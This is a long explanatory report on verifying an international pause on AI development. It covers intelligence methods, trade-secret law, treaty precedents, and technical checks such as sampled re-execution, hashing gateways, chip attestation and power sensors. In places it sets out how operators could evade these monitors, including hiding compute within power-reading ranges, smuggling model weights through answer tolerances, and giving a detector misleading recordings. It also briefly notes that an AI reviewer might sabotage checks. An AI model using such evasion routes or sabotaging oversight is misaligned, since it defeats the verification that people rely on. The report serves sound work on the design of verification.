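Intelligence agencies would watch known AI experts and companies through intercepted communications, informants, and records of hiring and chip rentals. They would also have to look for projects they had never heard of. Scher thinks this is harder than finding a secret weapons program, because chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a noticeable physical presence, and research needs few of them. Intelligence work does not require the suspect's cooperation. But Baker and colleagues expect states with weak agencies to rely on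 those with strong ones, so many parties would have to trust American or Chinese findings.

Under automated code review, an AI system would read all the code at declared companies and flag anything that looked like restricted research. It could also read experiment logs and documents, and it might report only its verdict, to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that each company had submitted everything. They would also need an AI reviewer that nobody could trick and that would not sabotage the check.

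Inference monitoring would use software to scan users' requests to an AI model, the model's answers and the tools it uses for signs that it is doing forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some dangerous uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the scan covers everything would be much harder. Users can disguise their requests, and because inference needs relatively few chips, even a small unmonitored cluster would be a serious gap.

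A covert group might develop a better algorithm on hidden chips and then want to use it in a large data center. Inspectors would be monitoring large data centers, so they could examine the code for each training run and reject any important method that was not already public. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains from better algorithms appear at scale, this check would deny violators much of the benefit of their work. It would not stop a state that has its own hidden large data center.

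Governments could start now with whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Scher also suggests having several employees from different parts of a company sign statements that it is doing no restricted research. These statements cost little, but a competent cheat would sign a false one. The tools that exist today depend on people telling the truth or lying badly enough to be caught. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready within a year, and that AI systems able to examine sensitive material and release only a harmless result would take one to four years. Checks on what chips are doing need the most development.

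### When AI systems do the research

Those tools are much less useful if a secret project involves very few people. Scher argues that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems can do the work themselves. Rewards and offers to move a person's family abroad would not give an AI system a reason to report the project. The builders of a hidden data center might still report that it exists, but they would not know what the systems inside were working on.

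Automated AI research may not be far off. IFP, a US policy institute, interprets the July 2026 letter from AI company employees as a claim that their companies are close to fully automating AI research. Scher said in June that humans were still important to this research, but he expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

One advantage for inspectors, in his view, is that reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer moral and legal objections than reading a scientist's messages. But AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware.

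An agreement could try to prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because nobody yet knows how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If capable models already exist, the parties would have to protect the weights from theft, and Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. A state that had stolen a copy before the pause would need only hidden chips to run it.

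### What counts as forbidden research?

Inspectors also need to know which research is restricted. The draft agreement restricts improvements in training methods that would "significantly increase" general AI systems' capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build them. It also covers better AI chips and advances in making them. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, which scientists could pursue under monitoring, or prohibited.

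Which research a halt covers depends heavily on its wording. Article VIII of a similar draft treaty, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement to frontier models' capabilities or efficiency, and all research into approaches to AI beyond machine learning. FlashAttention, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, gives the same mathematical result as the older method with the same number of operations, but finishes sooner. The book's treaty would cover it if it were new today, but under the draft agreement, lawyers could argue about whether a time saving is a dramatic reduction in compute.

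The exemption for specialised systems is also hard to apply. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it on translation between English and two other languages. An official at the time might well have approved that as work on a specific application, and could have learned little from the small experiments about what the design could do at scale. Scher admits that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult, and leaves it to others to decide where to draw the line.

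Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Researchers developed training on human ratings largely to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made the models far more useful, and Barnett names it as a source of algorithmic progress. Banning such work would delay the safety research that many supporters of a pause want to make time for, while exempting safety research would give every AI company a reason to relabel its projects as safety work.

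American courts might not accept a broad ban in any case. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines whether the US government could treat AI research as secret, as it does nuclear weapons design. To stop researchers from publishing, the government would have to show with hard evidence that the harm would be "direct, immediate, and irreparable". According to the paper, nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and this might still be true when a case reached the Supreme Court.

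### The danger of repression

A ban with uncertain limits would give officials wide discretion, and some of Scher's mechanisms would also give them access to researchers' computers, homes and conversations. He warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use the monitoring for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk compared with search warrants and software that records employees' computer activity. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrants, and that automated reviews bring in a human only when they find something suspicious. A researcher's home country might also oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors.

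That last safeguard works only if the home country protects the researcher. In a state that jails its critics, an official in the room is more likely to keep the researcher quiet than to protect them, and the government could use a treaty's list of high-risk researchers as a reason to follow them.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing without an agreement is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. To others, the agreement would create new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

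## How do trade secrets limit what inspectors may see?

Inspectors who read a company's code or sit in its laboratory would see not only evidence of violations but also the methods that make its models better than its rivals'. Companies treat most of these methods as trade secrets. The law seldom lets a company keep such secrets from its own regulator. The harder problem is protecting them after an inspector has seen them, especially if the inspector answers to a body in which a rival state has a say.

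### What an AI company can call a trade secret

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, called TRIPS, binds all WTO members, including the United States and China. Article 39 sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with that kind of information, or easy for them to get. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

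The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) uses almost the same words. American federal law, which Congress amended through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, differs mainly in detail. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021) lists many kinds of information that can qualify, including formulas, designs, methods and codes, and their economic value need only be potential.

Much of what an AI company knows about building models could meet these conditions:

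| Possible secret | What a rival would gain | How hard it is to carry away |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished model without the cost of training it | Hundreds of gigabytes or more |
| Training code | Months of engineering work | Fits on a memory stick |
| Data recipe (which sources, in what proportions, how filtered) | Better models from the same chips | A page or two |
| Failed experiments | No need to repeat them | Often a sentence each |
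| Plans | Warning of new products and chip purchases | A few sentences |

WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, counts failed experiments among valuable secrets because a competitor who knows what failed can save time and money. In AI, one failed experiment can occupy many chips.

According to WIPO, a secret combination of publicly known parts can also qualify as a trade secret. This matters for training data, much of which comes from the public web. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that the legal conditions generally fit well-defined know-how better than huge collections of material from public sources. A company therefore has a stronger claim to its method for filtering and mixing web pages than to the pages themselves. The method may also be worth more. In *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, the lawyer Giulia Maienza writes that an AI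 system's competitive edge often lies in how its developers train it, and that they increasingly rely on trade secrets alongside or instead of patents.

A company that publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, can no longer claim them as a trade secret, but it can still keep secret how it prepared its training data.

### Why a leaked secret is gone for good

Inventors who want a patent have to publish the invention. In return they get an exclusive right to it, which under TRIPS must last at least 20 years from the application. Even someone who makes the same discovery independently needs the patent holder's permission to use it.

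A trade secret requires no application and can last indefinitely, but WIPO explains that protection ends once the information becomes generally known in the field. The owner also has no claim against a competitor who arrives at the same idea through honest research. American law expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works. A court can award damages against a person who leaks a secret, but it can't restore secrecy once the industry knows the information.

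Showing a trade secret to an inspector does not by itself end its legal protection. According to WIPO, information shared with a few partners under a confidentiality agreement still counts as secret. But an inspector could pass the secret on without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose an inspector sees an unusual training method in March, and a company in the inspector's home country starts using it in September. Because there is no official register of trade secrets, the owner would first have to show that the method met the three conditions for a trade secret, and then that the rival had not developed it independently. If the method went to a secret state project, the owner might never find out, and any lawsuit would probably have to go through that state's courts.

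Ideas that can be described briefly are the hardest trade secrets to protect from inspectors. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it over a connection limited to one megabit a second would take about six months, so the company would have a good chance of noticing. A thousand-word description of a new training method would take about a twentieth of a second to send over the same connection, and an inspector could remember it without copying anything.

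Trade secret law can protect secrets that people carry in their heads, but it also lets people use the skills they have learned. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, guidance on jury instructions from an American federal appeals court, notes that an employee's personal skills and talents are not trade secrets. The EU directive likewise lets employees use experience and skills they acquired honestly. These rules deal with people who change jobs, but inspectors present a similar difficulty, because anyone expert enough to recognise a forbidden training method could probably use it as well.

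### What regulators may already demand

Trade secrecy does not give a company a general right to withhold information from its government. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in force rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities, or even to the public, in the public interest. The older TRIPS agreement similarly leaves governments free to require secret test data before they approve new medicines or farm chemicals, but they must protect the data from unfair commercial use.

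Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects trade secrets that the authorities obtain, but Margoni and King argue that companies cannot withhold information simply by declaring it secret. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's highest court rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority to weigh each claim. Margoni and King want AI companies to have to prove that something needs to be secret, and a public authority to decide and record its reasons. The court has not applied this reasoning to AI models, so this remains their reading of the law. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies could obstruct the Act by claiming secrecy for basic functions of their systems.

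*Article 92*, as officially published by the European Commission, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's written information is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), evaluators' access may include the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

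The same regulation also protects the company. Before the Commission appoints outside experts, it examines their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must promise confidentiality and follow security procedures, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect business secrets. If it later brings a case, it can restrict unredacted evidence to named outside lawyers and technical experts, so that the accused company's own staff do not see other firms' secrets. These rules are so recent that nobody knows how a company would react to a demand for its weights.

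The Act has stricter rules on source code for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, authorities may see the code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other tests and documents have failed to settle the matter. Inspectors under a pause could likewise start with the least sensitive evidence.

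American state laws protect secrets mainly by letting companies redact the documents they must publish. The law firm ZwillGen reports that California's SB 53 lets developers remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the same, but a developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, so investigators could still ask for it.

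State officials also receive material that the public does not. New York's law provides for confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, and exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. In California, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials may pass reports of serious incidents to the federal government but must consider the risk to trade secrets when they do.

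The EU rules come closest to what a pause would need, because they let a foreign authority examine American models. But the EU does not compete with the United States for the lead in AI, and American companies have much less reason to fear leaks to the EU than to China.

### How chemical plants accepted inspectors

International inspectors already visit private companies that have secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of ordinary chemical plants because many weapons ingredients also have peaceful uses. For example, one chemical used in making ink can also be used to make mustard gas. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

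Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, should ask only for the information it needs. Only staff who need confidential material for their work may see it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

A second set of rules, called managed access, lets a host shield sensitive items from inspectors while still showing that it complies. When inspectors arrive to investigate a suspicion, the host may put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, which keeps the rest of a company's formula private. It can also ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve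 the suspicion in another way.

These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to block it within 12 hours. According to Scher, no state had requested a challenge inspection by June 2026.

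It is hard to say how much of this reluctance comes from secrecy. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it learned of the suspicious site, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also respond with a request of its own. Routine visits are good evidence that companies will tolerate inspectors when there are clear limits on what they can see. There is no comparable evidence that managed access works against a state with something to hide, because nobody has tried it in a challenge inspection.

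### Why biological inspections never began

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

American officials feared that inspectors would expose confidential business information from the country's drug and biotechnology companies. They also wanted to protect research on defences against biological weapons, and they thought the protocol might weaken export controls. Above all, they did not believe it would catch violators. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, also lists commercial secrecy as one of several disputes that defeated the protocol.

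Better protection for companies would probably not have saved it, because the American doubts about detection would have remained. Those doubts had a lot to do with the technology. The article draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biological weapons with missiles in fixed silos. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Inspectors would therefore have had to look closely at legitimate businesses, and might still have been unsure.

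This makes the dispute over secrecy worse. A government might accept some risk to its companies in return for reliable information about a rival's weapons, but it has little reason to accept that risk if the information is doubtful.

### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors can do this without learning much about how a plant works. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools.

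One tool is the physical inventory listing, in which a plant reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material and any changes since the last report. The IAEA uses these lists and data from its own visits to calculate whether any material is missing. It also compares the lists with trade data, news reports and scientific papers, which makes a false declaration harder to sustain.

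The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps states' declarations confidential. Under its standard agreement, a state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive plant designs on its own territory instead of handing over a copy. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because a company might let an inspector read its code on the company's own computer but would not want to send it to an office abroad.

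Krawec suggests that AI developers or data center operators submit confidential inventories of the chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment at each site. Companies might be more willing to take part if the lists stayed private. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

The nuclear system also places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, so the agency has never had to monitor their weapons programs. Under a pause, inspectors would have to examine the most advanced AI projects in these two countries.

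### When the secret belongs to a state

Governments worry about military secrets as well as commercial ones. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

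Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations, according to War on the Rocks. Every visit was also an opportunity for spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty text, so a compromise on five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

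In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare mainly because the access each side needs to check the other's compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that one side will accept is no more than the most that the other will allow. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

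The problem is most severe when a state can't check compliance from outside and inspectors have to enter sites where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side. In a large data center, the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what their network traffic looks like. According to War on the Rocks, the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

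Better satellites and sensors should help, because a state that can learn more from them needs fewer visits. In 1963, better seismology would have allowed Washington to settle for fewer than seven visits. The article mainly argues that AI complicates this, because software that helps an inspector detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power use, hiring and satellite images, the reports might also show when its next model is due. Inspectors could also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems.

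Better analysis reduces the access inspectors need, but it may also reduce the access the inspected side is willing to give. Agreement becomes easier only if the access needed falls faster than the access offered, and nobody has measured this for AI. The article calls for monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. It says that the idea that this could work against a hostile state is a conjecture.

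The article discusses a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could continue them. Under a pause, a covert project would gain on a country that had stopped, so each side would probably want more access before signing.

### How well the precedents fit AI

The nuclear precedent fits the hardware best. Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count containers of uranium, and few factories make the chips. A chip inventory reveals nothing about a company's algorithms, although it reveals how much computing power a country has. The precedent is less helpful for finding out how the chips have been used. The next count will show that diverted uranium is missing, but it won't show that chips spent a month on a forbidden training run, because the chips are still there.

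Inspectors could in principle check whether a training run exceeded a FLOP limit without learning what made the model good, just as chemical inspectors can test a sample for a listed chemical without learning the rest of the formula. There are also far fewer frontier AI companies than chemical plants, so under a pause every major site could have inspectors whom both sides have vetted.

Managed access would need to change a great deal for data centers, though. In a chemical plant the host can log off and cover the computers, but in a data center the computers are what the inspectors have come to see. Access would also have to be faster. The chemical convention lets a challenged state keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a nerve agent can survive that long in pipes and soil, but a forbidden training run could be over in three days,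 and the operator could then delete the records. Inspectors would need logs that nobody can alter, or people already on site.

A research ban is closer to the biological case. The equipment may be small, the same people can do permitted and forbidden work, and inspectors may still be uncertain after a close look. They have no list of forbidden ideas to test a sample against. To decide whether a training method is new, they have to understand it, and the method is often what the company wants to protect. Trade secrets are therefore a much bigger obstacle to a ban on research than to a cap on training.

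A competitor that obeyed the pause would gain little from a leaked training method until the pause ended, because it could not train a bigger model. A covert project could use the method immediately, and methods that save compute would help most where chips are scarce. An inspectorate that had studied every leading laboratory would have many such methods in its files, so it would need better security than any of the companies it inspects.

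## Can inspectors check compliance without learning secrets?

Inspectors can check some things. Several designs would let the operator of a data center prove particular facts about its computing without revealing its models or its users' data, and some gave good results on single chips in 2026. The published tests are still far from reproducing the conditions of a full data center whose owner wants to cheat.

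### What the operator would have to prove

A pause would probably let companies keep running their existing models. Suppose a company says that one of its data centers is used only to serve an approved chatbot. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, lists this kind of claim among those that such tools should be able to prove. The company wants to keep the model's weights secret, and inspectors don't need to read users' conversations.

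Inspectors would have to establish that the company is using the approved model, that the answers came from it, and that the chips did nothing else. They can start with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single number in the weights, the hash changes completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. Regulators could therefore record the approved model's hash and later compare it with the hash of the model in the data center. A match shows that the company has the approved file, but not that the chips are running it, which is harder to verify.

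| Design | What it can show | What inspectors learn besides |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample of the work | Whether the operator's records are true | Hashes and the amount of traffic |
| Chips that report on themselves | Which software and model a chip loaded | Hashes of the software and model |
| Power sensors | Whether activity matches the declared work, and a rough limit on the total | Patterns that may say a lot about the model |
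| Automated reviewers | Anything the reviewer is able to judge | How often the verdicts come and what they are |

### Re-running a sample of the work

In the best-developed design, the operator commits to a record of its work before it knows which parts anyone will check:

1. The operator stores every request and answer, and gives inspectors a hash of each record. If it altered a record later, the hash would no longer match.
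2. Inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the records behind those hashes, together with the model, to a separate data center that both sides have examined and guard jointly.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the hashes, put the same requests through the approved model again and compare the answers.
5. Inspectors receive only the result.

The same method works for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version designed for customers who want to check an AI provider's work. It divides a training run into blocks that a checker can re-run independently, so many computers can share the job.

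A few thousand random checks can catch an operator who falsifies even a small share of its records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Checking records also can't reveal work that the operator never recorded.

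The comparison also has to tolerate small differences, because chips and software round numbers in slightly different ways. *DiFR* (2025) examined how to tell these harmless differences from a real change to the model. It ran three open models in the correct configuration, in that same configuration on different chips or software, and in altered configurations, collecting about a million fragments of output for each. Any tolerance leaves some room to hide information in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out through the answers from a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days. They expect exactly repeatable computing to close most of this gap, and note that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for it in April 2026.

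Committing to the work adds little computing time. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the commitments and checks for a model with 13 billion weights added 0.97% to the operator's computing time and 0.12% for the checker. The jointly guarded data center would be far more expensive and a tempting target for spies, since secrets from every inspected company would pass through it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building such a facility as an open task. Amodo is working on a pilot of the re-running method with one rack of H200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100.

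### Recording everything that enters or leaves

To make sure the record is complete, Cankaya and colleagues propose routing every cable between the data center and the outside world through a gateway that hashes the traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator a copy of what the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Inspectors can also use splitters to check that nobody has altered the hashes on the way. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them so that neither can choose the result.

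This means the two sides never have to trust the same processor. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a broader system on the same principle, and says people need to try to break it on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

The gateway records what crosses the data center's boundary, but not what the chips do inside. An operator might still train a forbidden model there, though it would have trouble getting the model out unnoticed. Someone also has to watch the building to make sure data can't leave another way. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than salaries. As of June 2026 they had only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries around 2,500 times as much, although existing network equipment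 already does similar work at that speed.

### Chips that report on themselves

Some chips support attestation, which means they can use a secret key to sign a statement about the software they have loaded. For the approved chatbot, each chip would report the hash of the model and of the program running it, so inspectors would not need to see the weights or the conversations.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's version on the H100 is currently the most relevant because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. It suits checks on single chips better than checks on large training runs, which need many chips working together, but Nvidia has indicated that a future generation will support multi-chip work. The review rates the technology as needing more research before governments can rely on it. If engineers find a flaw in the cryptography built into a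 chip, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

Another possibility is to add a separate device to each AI chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed devices that could automatically both verify and guarantee that a chip follows an agreement. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips.

### What power readings can prove

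A sensor clamped around a power cable measures the chip from outside, so the operator's software can't falsify the reading. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether such a sensor could be used to identify what one H200 chip was doing. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work 97% of the time, even for models that were new to it.

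In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a different method, which needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the GPU's supply current during declared work and treats any other pattern as suspicious. Over 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

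One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a very good result for one chip. But the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It served a model for less than half an hour, which is too short to show how often that work would set off an alarm. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data center raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day, though nobody knows whether the rate would carry over. The test also used a single model with 168 million weights, while a commercial operator may serve many models under changing demand, and inspectors would need a recording of each type of work. They would have to witness those recordings, because Kimpson found that a deliberately misleading one can make the system miss training without any sign of a problem. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so a harmless program can cause one.

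Power readings are much less useful for working out how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation varies, and the operator controls many of the factors that affect it. Suppose the declared work could have used anything between 80 and 100 units of energy. If the meter shows 100, the inspector can't tell whether the declared work used all of it or used 80 and left 20 for undeclared work.

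Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turned this into a formula and measured the ranges on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared number format. This ratio can exceed one because the chip does more operations per second with less precise numbers. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions, the ratio fell to 0.059 at best. Even that is too high to rule out, by itself, a run above 10²⁴ FLOP at a 10,000-chip site, which would require leaving no more than about 3% unexplained.

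These sensors also create a secrecy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to work out a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. A foreign inspector could therefore use the probe to spy as well as to check compliance. Their software did almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors might be able to use a slower sensor that picks up less other information, but somebody would have to test how much it still revealed. The sensor also requires physical access and probably a permanent presence at the site.

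### Reviewers that report only a verdict

Hashes and power readings can't answer some complicated questions, such as whether training data is meant to teach a forbidden skill. An AI reviewer could read the data inside a sealed computer system and report only its verdict, as in Scher's proposal for research code.

The two sides would first have to agree on a reviewer and a definition of a violation. They would also have to accept verdicts without seeing all the evidence. If the reviewer wrongly accused a company, the company might have to reveal its secrets to clear itself. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such systems would be ready between late 2025 and late 2028.

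### Who makes the equipment, and who has access to it?

All these methods depend on equipment that one side could have tampered with. If chips report on themselves, China would have to trust chips designed in the United States, and American inspectors would have to trust chips that a Chinese operator had kept for years. Software updates can't repair a weakness built into a chip, and Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

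Inspectors could examine the equipment more closely, but this would expose more secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that chipmakers use open designs for the security features, and that inspectors scan finished chips to confirm that they match those designs. Chipmakers would have to publish designs they now keep secret, and reliable scanning is still an open research problem. The operator would need to run similar checks on the sensors and network taps, to know that a foreign device does only what the inspectors say.

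The War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that fear of espionage and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first state more worried about espionage. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it helps spies as well as inspectors, so a technical improvement can make an agreement less likely.

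Part of this cycle is political. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a complete test ban seized on a real technique for muffling explosions. They assumed it would work well and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to use. Scientists could narrow the range of plausible answers, but they could not say how much risk a government should accept. The same could happen with a cap on training, because someone can always think of another way a rival might cheat.

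The power measurements fit this argument well. Most of the improvement from 1.16 to 0.059 came from giving inspectors more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work. The gateway may be a counterexample, since it is meant to give inspectors a complete record while showing them only hashes. If it works, better assurance won't always require more exposure. But the gateway is still only a design, and Daley's argument relies mainly on history and reasoning, so there is no direct evidence yet about which effect would be stronger for AI.

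Daley doesn't think anyone can break the cycle completely. To slow it, he wants tests of what each tool detects and what it leaks, including what an opponent could learn by combining many reports. Independent groups would repeat the tests using assumptions both sides had agreed on beforehand, which would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a state adversary.

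Scientists spent two decades on similar tests for the nuclear test ban, and AI can't wait nearly that long. One AI testbed is already under way. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an independent team that will attack a combination of tools on working hardware and publish the results even if the tools fail. The first version has 16 H100s in two servers, the same number of chips that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring.

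### Could inspectors simply watch?

According to an article in AI Frontiers, states could begin without any of this technology by having inspectors work alongside laboratory staff. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could use AI to search the company's files. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the article, so giving inspectors access might be fairly simple.

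Inspection is a convincing way to find violations at known companies. An inspector who sees the code, the computing records and the people doing the work has several chances to notice a forbidden project, so doesn't need a perfect sensor. The inspector could also check whether companies obey limits on research, which a power meter can't do. Finding projects elsewhere would still require chip tracking and intelligence work.

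The drawback is that each company would give up nearly all its secrets to its main foreign rivals. According to an article in AI Frontiers, this loss of secrecy would change little because employees move between firms and publish research, and states can already steal secrets by hacking or bribing staff. On this view, any country that raced ahead would probably lose its methods to its rival anyway.

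This goes too far, because a spy gets part of the material and may not know what is missing, while an inspector with access to the code and work logs can ask an employee to explain them. Finke's estimate that the United States leads China by around seven months also suggests that leaks have not made the two equal, although the American lead in chips could explain much of the gap. The article's comparison with nuclear inspections goes too far too. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades and could do so without learning how to build better ones, but inspectors at an AI company may learn from the code how to build a better system.

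Governments would also have secrets at risk. If the company's staff or data centers also did military or intelligence work, the state would have to move that work elsewhere or let foreign inspectors near it. Moving it would protect the secrets but create a site the inspectors could not enter, which the other side would probably see as a hiding place. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do.

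Checking a cap on training would require less access than this. Inspectors could stay in the data centers and ask for code only when something looked wrong. They would have little need for the messages and work logs, which matter mainly for limits on research. AI Frontiers suggests that human inspections could support a slowdown for many years while the two countries develop better tools. Those tools would protect secrets that inspectors had not yet seen, but inspectors would still know the ones they had read in the first year.

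## What do AI companies reveal about work in progress?

AI companies publish a fair amount about the models they have released and very little about the ones they are still building. Trade secret law, which gives a company the right to keep particular facts from others, explains only part of this. Outsiders may lack other information only because the company prefers not to publish it or because nobody with the power to demand it has asked. For example, no leading company routinely publishes the dates on which its training runs stopped, though these would be of little use to a rival's engineers. A simple duty to report would make much of this information available, but protecting trade secrets would also require rules about who may see what.

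### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider who wanted to confirm that a company had halted development would need at least five kinds of information.

| Information | Why it matters | What leading companies publish in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
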